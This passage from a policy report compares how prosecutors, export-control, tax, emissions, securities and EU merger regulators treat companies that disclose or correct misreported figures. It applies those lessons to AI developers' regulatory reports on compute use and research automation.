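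A prompt correction may still persuade prosecutors that the original figure was a mistake, or that the case isn't worth bringing. But the department's definition of a declination presupposes an offence. In the November 2024 version of its policy, a declination was a decision not to bring a case that the department would have prosecuted or settled criminally if the company had not come forward, cooperated, reformed and paid. If the department would have dropped the case anyway, its decision didn't count.

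The size of the fine may matter less here than in bribery cases. The usual maximum for a company convicted of a federal felony is $500,000 per offence, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. A bribe typically wins a contract with a known profit, but it would be hard to calculate what a developer gained by reporting 30%. If nobody could calculate it, the maximum cut of 75% would save the developer at most $375,000 per offence. Avoiding a conviction would probably be worth far more, because a conviction would damage its standing with government customers and investors.

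The policy also covers only criminal cases against companies. Most understatements are likely to come from mistakes or carelessness, which the false-statement law does not cover, so developers would need penalty credit from the civil regulator for those. Even if the Justice Department declined to prosecute, that regulator or a state could still seek its own fine.

### Do companies that disclose pay less?

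The evidence comes mainly from foreign bribery, where self-reporting has the longest history and, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Do Companies Benefit from Self-Disclosing FCPA Violations*, reveals most violations. In a student thesis that he later published in a law journal, Bruce Hinchey compared 40 cases from 2002 to 2009 by dividing each company's penalty by the size of the bribe. Companies that had reported themselves paid somewhat more per dollar of bribe than the others.

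Critics of the department took this as proof that companies don't benefit from disclosure. But Hinchey did not adjust for other differences between the cases, and companies may be more likely to disclose when the evidence against them is strong or the bribery is widespread. The blog compares the mistake to concluding that hospitals are dangerous because hospital patients die more often than other people.

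Stephen Choi and Kevin Davis, law professors at New York University, studied actions from 2004 to 2011 and adjusted for the size of the company and of the bribe. Companies that had disclosed received slightly lower penalties, but the difference was not statistically significant. Disclosure was a side issue in their paper, and they too lacked data on how strong the evidence was or how many managers took part.

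Leasure (2016), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and the benefits of voluntary disclosure*, analysed all FCPA cases, adjusted for more factors, and did find a measurable benefit from disclosure, but only when the bribe was below a certain amount. Larger bribes may involve misconduct for which prosecutors refuse leniency, or the largest cases may be too few and too varied to show a pattern. If credit does shrink as the violation grows, the policy would be weakest for a developer that had hidden 18 points of automation, whose correction a regulator would want most.

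More careful adjustment can't solve the selection problem, because the data leave out two groups of companies that paid nothing, and nobody knows which group is larger. The first group bribed, kept quiet and got away with it, so omitting them makes silence look more expensive than it is. The second group disclosed and then heard no more from prosecutors. The department hardly ever published these decisions not to prosecute before 2016, and their absence makes disclosure look more expensive than it is.

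The studies compare penalties only among companies that the government penalised, so they don't show how likely the government is to find out about a bribe that a company has just discovered. They also mostly cover the years before the 2016 pilot, when there was no published discount, so they can't show how well the current promise of a declination works.

More recent settlements do suggest that prosecutors distinguish between the two groups. Andrews and colleagues found that no company that settled an FCPA case under the 2023 policy without a timely, voluntary disclosure got the full 50% cut available to it. AAR and Albemarle, which both came forward but did not meet that standard, got 45% each. That is close enough to the maximum that a company could decide to wait, cooperate if caught, and still pay about half. Andrews and colleagues describe companies that do this because they think the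 department may never discover the misconduct.

### Who has received a declination?

Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counts five corporate declinations in 2025, more than in each of the previous few years. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts three under the Criminal Division's policy and one under a parallel National Security Division policy, and reports that the number of declinations in which the company gave up its gains has stayed fairly constant for four years. The two law firms probably differ over whether to include cases that prosecutors dropped without any payment.

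By the end of July 2026, the department had announced three declinations under the new policy, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The first, on March 19, went to the French medical device maker Balt over alleged bribes to a doctor at a state-owned hospital. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ issues first declination under new department-wide CEP in FCPA matter* reports that Balt gave up about $1.2 million in profits. The German engineering company Bosch received the second in June.

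The third, Campus Eye, is the case most like a false filing. According to the department, the eye-care business was involved in a scheme that billed Medicare and other insurers for unnecessary or duplicate tests and collected more than $3.7 million. Campus Eye found the scheme, reported it, handed over data on the patients and payments affected, and rewrote its billing policies. It agreed to pay only $1 million because a forensic accountant's analysis persuaded prosecutors that a larger sum would threaten its survival.

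Medicare knew what it had paid, so the department could measure the harm in dollars. A regulator that had relied on an inaccurate figure of 30% for two quarters might have delayed an examination or misjudged a trend, but it could not put a dollar amount on that harm. Benefit recapture would then depend on what the developer had saved, for example by postponing safeguards, and the two sides could argue for a long time about the amount.

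The department spared Campus Eye but charged its former chief executive with health care fraud and paying kickbacks. Duva has said that the policy "doesn't cover individuals", and a company can't earn full credit without naming those involved. A manager who had ordered the 30% figure would have a strong reason to oppose disclosure, and at a small or secretive company that manager might help make that decision. A rule that relies on the company reporting itself works better if someone else, such as the board or an outside auditor, can also start the process.

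## What do export-control agencies offer, and what happens to companies that stay silent?

The EPA and the Justice Department reward companies that come forward, and a company that finds a violation and keeps quiet generally loses only the reward. The agency that enforces US export controls goes further and treats the decision to keep quiet as a reason for a higher penalty. It also resembles a future regulator of AI developers more than the EPA does, because it works on national security and belongs to the Commerce Department, where the FRONTIER bill would send developers' quarterly summaries.

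The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US export controls. Exporters need a BIS licence to send some goods, software and technology abroad. They also need one to send anything the rules cover to a company on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the US considers a security or foreign-policy risk. The rules also cover some goods made and sold entirely outside the United States, if the factory used certain US technology. BIS acknowledges that many violations come from carelessness or honest misreadings of the rules.

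### A short notice first, the full account later

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), in effect since that September, sets the current terms. Anyone who may have broken the export rules can disclose it, including universities and individuals. For a significant violation, a company first sends a brief notice "as soon as possible" after discovery. It then has 180 days to send a full account of what happened, who was involved and how it will prevent a repeat, with supporting documents and a signed certification. BIS recommends checking the previous five years of transactions. Missing the 180-day deadline isn't a new violation, but the company can lose some or all of its credit.

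If the full account follows the short notice on time, BIS treats everything in it as disclosed on the day of the notice, including violations that the notice did not mention. The date matters because a company earns credit only if it discloses to BIS before the government has learned much the same information from another source and opened an inquiry.

This would suit AI developers. A developer could warn the regulator not to rely on the 30% figure on the day it noticed that its software had misclassified agents' work, and work out the right one afterwards. It should get far less than 180 days to correct the figure, though.

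BIS has a simpler process for minor violations, which are those that involve none of its aggravating factors, such as recklessness, managers' awareness or harm to national security. BIS's examples include immaterial errors in export filings and records lost in a flood. A company can list a whole quarter's minor violations in one spreadsheet, and BIS generally replies within 60 days with a warning letter or a letter closing the matter. If officials suspect a more serious violation, they can demand the full account.

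When the only mistake is in the electronic filing that exporters submit for a shipment, the company notifies BIS and must correct the filing with the Census Bureau before doing anything more with the goods. A developer correcting its figure from 30% to 31% could use a similar channel, which would leave officials more time for one that has to correct its figure to 48%.

### What disclosure does to the fine

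BIS starts from a base penalty that depends on the value of the shipment, whether the case is "egregious", and whether the company disclosed it. The most that BIS can impose for one violation is twice the shipment's value or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. The fixed sum was $364,992 in 2024. For an unlicensed shipment worth $10 million, the upper limits on the base penalty are:

| | Company disclosed | BIS found out another way |
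|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Half the value: $5 million | Full value: $10 million |
| Egregious case | Half the legal maximum: $10 million | Legal maximum: $20 million |

Officials then raise or lower the penalty based on other factors. They no longer promise a set percentage for any of these factors, because companies had come to treat the published ranges as entitlements. In ordinary cases that don't justify a fine, BIS can instead require measures such as staff training.

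Until September 2024, BIS capped the penalties for ordinary cases. A company that disclosed an illegal $100 million shipment faced a fine of at most $125,000, and now it faces up to $50 million. BIS made the change because the old fines were too small to deter violations or make compliance spending worthwhile. But fines for hidden violations rose too, so disclosure still only halves the fine. That is enough to persuade only companies that think they are at least 50% likely to get caught.

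The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces sanctions, offers much the same. A qualifying disclosure can halve the base civil penalty, according to the trade-law firm behind STR Trade, and the office also considers the company's compliance programme and its efforts to fix the problem.

BIS rarely fines companies that disclose, so disclosure is more attractive than it looks from these numbers. According to the law firm Troutman, BIS has stressed that it resolved nearly all past disclosures with a warning letter or no action. A company that discloses a routine violation can expect no fine, though BIS does not guarantee it.

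### Silence as an aggravating factor

In a memo on April 18, 2023, Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, told staff to count it against a company if its compliance programme had uncovered a significant possible violation and the company had deliberately chosen not to report it. Until then, a company that found a violation and hid it risked only losing its discount, and the penalty guidelines stated that failing to disclose did not count as concealment. The trade newsletter WTTL reported that Axelrod wanted companies to understand the "risk calculus". The 2024 rule made non-disclosure an aggravating factor in its own right and deleted the sentence about concealment.

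Suppose an internal review finds that the $10 million shipment needed a licence, and that BIS would regard the case as ordinary. If the company discloses, the base penalty is at most $5 million. If it stays silent and BIS finds out, the base penalty is at most $10 million, and officials can now raise it for the silence, up to the legal maximum of $20 million. BIS hasn't said how much it would add. If the company assumes the maximum penalty in each case, it does better to disclose once its chance of getting caught exceeds 25%, compared with 50% if officials couldn't raise the penalty for silence. BIS can also bring charges over a hidden violation that it would otherwise have settled with a warning letter.

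BIS does not treat a company's failure to disclose as a separate violation unless another rule requires disclosure, so silence can affect a penalty only when there is an original violation.

BIS has also tried to make detection more likely by encouraging companies to report their competitors, because it had only about 150 agents for the whole country in early 2024, as Axelrod explained in a speech (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). A company whose tip leads to enforcement earns credit it can use in any future case against it, even an unrelated one. Exporters can see when a rival sells to a blacklisted customer, but AI developers would rarely be able to report each other because they can't see how a rival divides its compute.

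The new factor worsens the problem that Pfaff and Sanchirico described. A company that never looks for violations can't deliberately hide one, so companies have another reason not to look.

Axelrod saw this and warned companies that they could not escape the choice by "self-blinding". BIS can raise a penalty because a company had a poor compliance programme, or because its managers should have known of the violation from readily available information. It also considers whether the company arranged its business to avoid knowing. But these are matters of judgement for officials, and a company that neglected to check can dispute them more easily than it could dispute a memo proving that it knew.

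### Did more companies come forward?

In his January 2024 speech, Axelrod reported that BIS had received nearly 80% more disclosures of potentially serious violations in fiscal year 2023 than in 2022. The total number of disclosures stayed about the same, at nearly 500. He took this as evidence that the policies were working.

It is hard to credit the memo with much of the rise. The fiscal year runs from October to September, so the memo applied for only the last five and a half months. BIS had started a faster process for minor cases in June 2022. The United States also imposed sweeping new controls on exports to Russia in 2022 and on advanced chips for China that October, so companies had more rules to follow and more reason to check for violations. In April 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million, the agency's largest standalone administrative penalty, which must have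 frightened some companies regardless of the memo.

BIS also decides which disclosures are serious. It began sorting them into two tracks only in the last quarter of fiscal 2022, and Axelrod didn't explain how it had classified the earlier ones. With the total number of disclosures flat, part of the rise in serious ones could come from BIS classifying more of them as serious. Axelrod also didn't give the underlying numbers, so the increase could be from 50 to 90 or from 150 to 270.

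Even so, the figures are more encouraging than EPA's, because the disclosures that increased were the ones the regulator most wanted. The increase is consistent with companies responding to higher penalties for silence, but the figures don't show how much of it came from that rather than from the other causes.

### Exyte disclosed and paid anyway

Exyte is a German engineering company that helps build chip factories. Between March 2021 and March 2022, its Chinese subsidiary arranged 13 deliveries of flowmeters, pressure gauges and similar parts, worth $2,850,030, to a Beijing plant of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which was on the Entity List. None of the parts was sensitive enough to be on BIS's list of controlled items, and they came from suppliers already in China. The subsidiary knew who the customer was but didn't realise that a delivery within China could need a US licence.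 When Exyte learned of the deliveries, it investigated and disclosed them.

Exyte admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $1.5 million under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*. BIS announced the penalty in January 2026.

Exyte saved a little under half by disclosing, compared with the base penalty of at most $2.85 million for an ordinary undisclosed case. Its fine was still about $75,000 above the ordinary base limit for companies that disclose. Torres Trade Law's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) also concludes that disclosure helped, but it compares the fine with the legal maximum of more than $5 million. BIS would normally reserve that maximum for an egregious case, and this one looks like a mistake.

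Other companies have also paid fines after disclosing. This table compares their fines with the value of what they shipped, and includes one company that got no credit for disclosure.

| Company | Disclosed? | Value of shipments | Penalty | Penalty per dollar shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | Yes | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3 cents |
| Integra Technologies (2024) | Yes | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49 cents |
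| Exyte (2026) | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53 cents |
| Bosch (2026) | Yes | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50 cents |
| Applied Materials (2026) | No credit given | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | $2.00 |

Troutman points out that cases like Exyte's tend to involve semiconductors and Russian or blacklisted Chinese customers, the areas Washington cares about most. It adds that if BIS gets tougher on companies that disclose, more of them may deal with problems internally instead of disclosing them. Washington would also care about a research-automation figure that has jumped by 18 points, so a developer might expect to be treated like Exyte rather than receive the usual warning letter.

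### Applied Materials and the legal maximum

Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, sold to SMIC in the same period. In September 2020 BIS sent the company a letter requiring a licence for certain shipments to SMIC. While waiting for licences, the company began shipping partly built ion implanters (machines that embed charged atoms in silicon) from Massachusetts to South Korea. Workers finished and tested them there, and the company sent them on to SMIC without a licence. One managing director had told staff they needed to "go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

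The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 56 violations and sets a penalty of $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the equipment. The company must also audit its export compliance twice, and BIS can bar it from exporting for three years if it doesn't pay or complete the audits. The bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes the fine as the second-highest BIS had ever imposed.

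The order gives no credit for voluntary disclosure. Under the guidelines, disclosure would have halved the base penalty even in an egregious case, saving up to $126 million here.

Silence doesn't fully explain why Applied Materials paid nearly four times as much per dollar as Exyte. Applied Materials also had a direct warning from BIS, long experience with licences, and far more sensitive equipment. Nor does the case test the new factor. According to BIS, the company's trade staff wrongly concluded that enough work in South Korea made the machines foreign and therefore outside the rules. A company that believes its own reading of the law has not knowingly found a violation, and BIS's order does not list non-disclosure as a reason for the fine.

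### Criminal cases since March 2026

A disclosure to BIS can also lead to a referral to the Justice Department. For years its National Security Division was less lenient than the rest of the department, on the grounds that export violations harm national security. Under the division's 2024 policy, a company that disclosed, cooperated and reformed could expect a non-prosecution agreement. Under the department-wide policy of March 2026, such a company can expect a declination instead, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies To Export Control And Sanctions* (2026).

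Lawyers doubted that the division would follow through. In *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026) counted only four public resolutions in a decade under the old policy. In two of them the organisation was closer to a victim, because its own employees had deceived it. They also noted the division might regard most export crimes as too serious for a declination.

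The first example came in June, when the Department of Justice declined to prosecute Bosch. Over four years, two Bosch subsidiaries had sold sensors and software to Huawei that needed a US licence because of the technology used to make them. Bosch's US export-compliance team had two employees, and staff overlooked several warnings from other companies, including one that mentioned the Seagate fine. In its letter to Bosch's lawyers, the department cited the company's disclosure during its internal investigation, its cooperation, its 66 new compliance staff and the BIS fine.

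Bosch still had to give up its $11.4 million profit to the department. After the two agencies credited each other's penalties, it paid about $36.2 million in total, more than three times that profit. Leaving aside the risk of prosecution, and assuming Bosch expected the legal maximum if caught, staying silent would have cost less on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 25%. Several outside companies were already asking questions, so that chance may well have been higher.

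The case is less informative about deliberate crimes. Criminal liability here requires wilfulness, but Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not wilful, and the department agreed to stop investigating. Bosch had reported its mistakes to both agencies. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) advises other exporters to consider whether they should do the same.

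### A shipment leaves a record

BIS deals with highly technical rules, commercially sensitive information and, in its largest cases, a few big technology companies. An AI regulator would work in similar conditions but would have more difficulty getting evidence. When Bosch sold sensors to Huawei, there were invoices, customs papers and a customer, and other firms had noticed. BIS could base the fine on the value of the sale.

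A compute share has no buyer or price, but an examiner can at least reconstruct it if the developer keeps job logs. There may be no records from which to reconstruct an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. A developer that privately came to doubt such an estimate could maintain that it had found a difference of method rather than an error, much as Applied Materials relied on its own reading of the rules.

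BIS sometimes punishes a poor method. In February 2026 the thermal-camera maker Teledyne FLIR agreed to pay $1 million, partly because, according to Torres Trade Law, it had undervalued the US parts in its products since at least 2013 and wrongly concluded that some of them fell outside the rules. But BIS had a regulation that defined how to value the parts, and the mistake had led to shipments to China. Until a regulator defines "autonomous", it would have no comparable rule or violation to cite for a research-automation figure.

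The aggravating factor would still be useful against a developer that finds the missing 18 million chip-hours in June and decides not to correct its March filing, a decision current AI laws barely address. But BIS's version has no fixed deadline, so it is unclear how long a company can consider a correction before its silence counts as a choice. The choice must also be deliberate, so the factor would apply to a manager who decided against a correction but probably not to an officer who never opened the engineer's message.

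Export law can treat silence as an aggravating factor because of two other features that the state AI laws lack. First, BIS can fine a company for an innocent mistake, as it did Exyte, so there is always a violation whose penalty silence can increase. Under the states' good-faith exception, an honest and reasonable report of 30% is generally not a violation, so hiding the error later would not increase any penalty. Second, BIS can double an ordinary fine without exceeding the legal maximum, while California's $1 million cap would leave little room to fine a large developer more for staying silent.

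## How do tax, emissions, financial and merger rules treat corrected reports?

The programmes described so far cover many kinds of misconduct, from bribes to illegal exports. Rules on tax returns, emissions reports, company accounts and merger filings deal with a problem closer to the AI developer's, where a report contains a wrong figure and the authority needs the right one. US tax law has the clearest reward for correcting a report but sets no deadline, while US emissions law sets a firm deadline but offers no reward in its rule on revised reports.

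### A tax penalty that shrinks with the correction

A US taxpayer that carelessly pays too little owes the missing tax, interest, and a penalty. The penalty is 20% of the shortfall under govinfo's *Imposition of accuracy-related penalty on underpayments*. It rises to 75% if the shortfall is due to fraud, under the U.S. Code's *Imposition of fraud penalty* (2022).

Both penalties depend on the underpayment, which the regulation in eCFR's *§ 1.6664-2 Underpayment* defines as

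$$\text{underpayment} = W - (X + Y - Z)$$

where *W* is the tax the taxpayer really owed, *X* the tax shown on the return, *Y* any further tax the authority had already assessed or collected, and *Z* any rebates. A "qualified amended return" changes *X*. If the taxpayer files one in time, the extra tax counts as if the original return had shown it.

Suppose a company owed $10 million and its return showed $7 million, with *Y* and *Z* at zero. The underpayment is $3 million and the penalty is $600,000. If the company files a qualified amended return showing $10 million, the underpayment and the penalty both fall to zero. The company still pays the $3 million with interest, so it gains nothing from the error.

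If the amended return shows only $8 million, the underpayment is still $2 million, and the company owes a $400,000 penalty if the authority finds the rest. The penalty credit is proportional to the correction. Under a similar rule, a developer that raised its reported figure from 30% to 33% when the figure in its logs was 48% would reduce its penalty by only a sixth. Such a rule is simpler than Kaplow and Shavell's remedy for partial confessions, which requires the regulator to keep examining those who confess to a little. But it needs a penalty that rises with the size of the error, which the state AI laws do not have.

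Extra tax on an amended return doesn't count towards *X* if it relates to a fraudulent position on the original, but the company still gets credit for correcting honest mistakes in the same return. Suppose that $2 million of the company's shortfall came from a forgotten subsidiary and $1 million from invented invoices. A timely amended return removes the penalty on the $2 million, but the company still owes a penalty of 75% of the other $1 million, or $750,000.

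The US Supreme Court took a similarly strict view of fraud in *Badaracco v. Commissioner* (1984). The tax authority normally has three years to demand more tax, but no time limit after a fraudulent return. The Court rejected the taxpayers' argument that they had restored the three-year limit by later replacing their false returns with honest ones.

### A cut-off that the taxpayer may not see

An amended return qualifies only if the taxpayer files it before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, first contacts them about an examination of the return. The taxpayer is also too late once the IRS has contacted the promoter of a tax shelter the taxpayer used, or has served a "John Doe" summons, which requires a third party to identify customers whose names the IRS doesn't know. The IRS's *Return Related Penalties* (2026), the June edition of its staff handbook, lists much the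 same events.

Under the regulation, a correction can come too late to earn credit even if the IRS hasn't yet contacted the taxpayer. In one of the regulation's examples, the IRS serves a summons on a credit card company in November 2003, asking about customers who used cards issued through certain offshore banks in 2001 and 2002. One of those customers corrects its 2002 return the following May, before the IRS has contacted it, but gets no credit. In a further example, the customer keeps the card through 2003 and later amends its 2003 return. That correction is also too late, although the summons covered only the two earlier years.

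An AI regulator could copy this by asking a cloud provider for the chip use of all its large AI customers. Any customer with an uncorrected understatement would lose its chance of full credit that day, perhaps without knowing it, so a developer that delayed a correction until examiners approached could never be sure it still had time. But a developer that discovered an honest mistake a week later would lose that chance too, though it could not have acted sooner.

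First contact is a poor cut-off for companies that the tax authority examines almost every year, because an audit may begin before they have had a fair chance to find their mistakes. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2022-39* (2022) gives these companies a separate procedure. According to the accounting firm RSM, a company generally qualifies if at least four of its five previous returns fell under the IRS's programme for the largest corporations. It can avoid the accuracy penalty on an error by disclosing the error on a special form within 30 days of the IRS's written request for the form.

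Frontier AI developers would probably be in the same position because there are so few of them, and a rule that ended credit at the first contact would leave them little time to use it. A written request with a 30-day limit gives each company one last chance to correct its reports for credit, on a date the regulator chooses. It also weakens the incentive to look for errors early, since a company that expects the request can wait until then to search.

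### The 45-day emissions rule

Tax law gives a company a reason to amend but lets it choose when, whereas the greenhouse gas rule sets a deadline. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers about 8,200 large emitters (Chemnick 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*), each of which must file an annual report with the EPA. A company that discovers a substantive error in an old report must, within 45 days, submit a revised one that fixes every substantive error (eCFR, *What are the general monitoring, reporting, recordkeeping and verification requirements*).

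A substantive error is one that changes the amount of emissions in the report or otherwise prevents the EPA from checking the data. Any change to the total counts, even one caused by a small arithmetic mistake. An AI developer could make the second kind of error by reporting the correct 48% but attributing the hours to the wrong clusters, so that an examiner couldn't match the figure to the job logs. Both kinds of error count whether or not they were intentional.

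The EPA can also notify a company of a suspected error. The company then has 45 days to revise the report or show that the error doesn't exist or isn't substantive. According to *What must I do if EPA notifies me*, a help page for reporters, those 45 days include the time needed to analyse the problem and settle it with the agency. A company that emails the EPA before the deadline automatically gets 30 more days. It can get more if it shows that it can't practicably collect and process the data in time, but the total can't exceed 180 days from the first notification.

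The duty to revise lasts as long as the duty to keep records, which is three years for most reporters and five for those that must use the EPA's verification software. Because a missed deadline is a separate breach, the rule also covers a company that makes an honest mistake, discovers it later and hides it. The state AI laws don't cover this case. Even if the original report was reasonable, the company is in violation on day 46 after it discovers the error.

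The rule on revisions doesn't define discovery or waive any penalty. To get a waiver under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company generally has to disclose the violation within 21 days, so one that said nothing until it corrected its report on day 45 would miss the waiver deadline even though it made the correction on time. A legislature that wanted both a duty to correct and a penalty credit would need to start both deadlines on the same day.

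### What makes an emissions error identifiable

The EPA can insist on corrections because its rules prescribe how each industry must calculate its emissions. A company must use the same method throughout a reporting period unless it explains in writing why it had to change. It must also keep a monitoring plan that states which positions are responsible for collecting the data and how they collect it. If an AI regulator required the same, a developer could not switch from job logs to a staff survey mid-quarter without a written explanation. Such an explanation would cover changes of method like the one OpenAI made between its March and October figures.

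A flow meter used in the calculations generally has to read within 5% of a reference value. If it fails, its data are invalid from the hour of the failed test until it passes another, and the company has to fill the gap using prescribed procedures for missing data.

Job-sorting software could have a similar test. Staff could classify a sample of jobs by hand and compare their results with the software's. If they found 48,000 chip-hours of autonomous work and the software found 30,000, the software's total would be 37.5% too low and it would fail. The test would catch misclassification even if nobody suspected it, though it depends on people agreeing about which jobs are autonomous.

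The emissions programme may not last. The EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* lists a proposal of September 16, 2025 that would end most reporting duties and suspend the rest, which cover parts of the oil and gas industry, until 2034. The EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) explains that in February 2026 the agency moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March 31 to October 30 while it worked on the proposal. Chemnick reported that the agency expected to finish by the new deadline. But the proposal was still not final on October 13, according to Jones (2026), in *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*, so the 45-day rule was still in force then.

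### Loud and quiet corrections of company accounts

Listed companies in the United States correct their accounts in three ways, depending on how much the error matters. If the old accounts were materially wrong, the company issues a full restatement, known as a "Big R". It must also warn investors not to rely on the old accounts, in a notice due within four business days after the board or an authorised officer concludes that they are unreliable. The corrected accounts can follow months later. The notice serves the same purpose as the short first notice to export-control officials, but it is public.

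The four days run from the conclusion, not from the discovery of the error, so a company can spend weeks investigating before they begin. ARI's four-day limit for AI developers starts at discovery, but it is a deadline for updates on material changes in research automation. ARI has no equivalent notice for a past figure that the regulator should stop using.

A "little r" revision corrects errors that were too small to matter in any one year but have built up. Suppose a company with annual profits of $30 million overstates them by $1 million a year for five years. Correcting the whole $5 million in year five would distort that year's profit, so the company has to revise the earlier figures. It can do this the next time it publishes them, without the four-day notice. If the yearly errors are small and correcting the total would not distort the current year's profit, the company can make the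 whole correction in the current year's accounts, which accountants call an out-of-period adjustment.

That last method would be harmful in reports on research automation. If the developer that left out 18 million chip-hours in the first quarter added them to the second, when agents really used 48 million of 100 million hours, its second-quarter filing would show 66% instead of 48%. Companies can reasonably report one year's missing profits in the next because investors also care about the running total, but a regulator following the trend in automation would have two wrong figures instead of one.

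Companies decide with their auditors which errors are material. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) guidance, they can't rely on percentages alone. A small error can be material if it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit or affects compliance with a regulation. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's two-point error could matter more than a ten-point error if it kept the reported figure below a threshold in the company's safety framework.

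Revision, the quieter method, has become the usual one. In March 2022 Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, said that revisions had grown from about 35% of restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Better internal controls could explain this, since they catch errors while they are small. But managers also have a reason to call an error small. A rule the SEC adopted in 2022 requires listed companies to take back executive bonuses that depended on misstated figures, whoever was at fault. The rule covers full restatements and revisions but not out-of-period adjustments, so executives who help classify an error may have money at stake.

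Rebecca Files, Edward Swanson and Senyo Tse compared restatements that companies announced in the headline of a press release, in its body or in a footnote to the figures (*Stealth Disclosure of Accounting Restatements*, 2009). When the news was less prominent, share prices fell less and shareholders were less likely to sue. This suggests that a company can reduce its losses from a correction by making it hard to notice, although companies may save footnotes for less serious errors, and researchers can adjust for that only in part.

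Even in a confidential filing, which has no headline, a developer could obscure a correction by putting a revised first-quarter figure in a comparison column of its second-quarter report and hoping that nobody compares it with the original. Requiring developers to state on the form whether any earlier figure has changed would prevent this with little extra work.

*Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2021) treats errors that managers had judged immaterial as evidence of how reliable a company's reporting is. A regulator of AI developers could use small corrections in the same way. Four upward revisions of two points each would look harmless individually, but together they would suggest that the developer defines autonomous work too narrowly.

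### Does cooperation lower the penalty for misreporting?

The SEC and the Justice Department have long promised to take cooperation into account when a company has misreported its finances. *The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation* (Files, Martin and Rasmussen, 2012) examined 1,059 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2011 to see how much companies gained by cooperating. It counted a company as cooperative if the official documents explicitly credited it for cooperating.

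Credited companies paid 34.7% less, after adjusting for factors such as the nature of the violation and the type of company. At the average penalty of about $17.3 million, that saves $6 million. Companies that also ran an independent investigation and gave the results to the regulators saved 47%, or $8.2 million.

Cooperation had a cost too. It raised the chance that the government would charge the company itself, and not only its staff, from 75.7% to 87.5%. Putting the two results together gives a smaller benefit:

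$$\frac{0.875 \times (1 - 0.347)}{0.757} \approx 0.75$$

A cooperating company thus expected to pay about 25% less than one that did not cooperate. If the same figures applied to a company with an error nobody else knew about, it would do better to report the error only if it put its chance of otherwise facing an enforcement action above roughly 75%. This calculation overstates the benefit of staying silent, because the data leave out companies that came forward and faced no enforcement action. But a discount of this size is unlikely to persuade a company to report an error it thinks is well hidden.

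An earlier study by Files, also from 2012, looked at 127 companies that faced SEC enforcement after restating their accounts. According to Files and colleagues, companies that had announced their own independent investigation paid $37.4 million less on average. The difference is more than twice the average penalty in the larger sample. The 127 cases made up only 8% of the SEC's sanctions in her study period, 1997 to 2005, so a few very large penalties may have strongly influenced the result.

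However, a 2012 study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin found no link between cooperation and total penalties, and a 2009 study by Correia found a reduction only before 1999. Both studies counted penalties against employees as well as the company, so higher penalties for managers could hide a discount for the company. This can happen when a company cooperates by giving evidence against its own staff. Sunrise Senior Living, for instance, paid no penalty after giving the SEC substantial help, but two of its former officers paid penalties.

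Measuring cooperation by official statements also leaves out companies that cooperated but got no mention. Companies that regulators said they had rewarded did pay less, but a developer deciding whether to come forward doesn't know which group it will be in. Enforcement took 4.6 years on average. The documents gave no figure for the discount, so even the companies that received credit could not tell how much it had saved them.

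### Two merger filings that were wrong

In the European Union, companies planning a large merger must first notify the European Commission, which decides whether the deal would harm competition. If they learn of material changes or of information they should have included, they must tell the Commission without delay. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for supplying incorrect or misleading information, whether on purpose or through negligence.

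General Electric (GE) notified the European Commission on January 11, 2017 that it was buying LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades. GE stated that it was developing no offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. The Commission then learned from a third party that GE was offering customers a 12-megawatt offshore turbine. GE withdrew the notification on February 2 and filed a new one with correct information eleven days later. The Commission approved the purchase in March, and in April 2019 it fined GE €52 million for the incorrect information in the first notification.

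The correction got GE its approval but did not spare it the fine. GE made the correction only after someone else had informed the Commission, and the EPA, the Justice Department and the export-control agency also stop giving full credit at that point. The first version had already affected the Commission's review of a merger between two of GE's competitors, Siemens and Gamesa, because the Commission needed to know GE's plans to judge that merger. One developer's understated figure could similarly distort a government's estimate of how fast automation is moving across the industry.

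Facebook's error stood for much longer. When it notified the Commission of its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. It repeated this in reply to a request for information. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission found that matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. Facebook said its errors were not intentional. In May 2017 the Commission fined it €110 million, a little over 0.4% of its revenue in the previous year.

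The Commission gave Facebook credit for cooperating, because the company had admitted the infringement and given up its rights to see the file and to have a hearing. This saved the Commission work only after it had brought its case, so the credit was closer to a settlement discount than to penalty credit for a correction. The Commission's announcement didn't include the size of the credit, so it is of little use to another company deciding whether to correct a filing.

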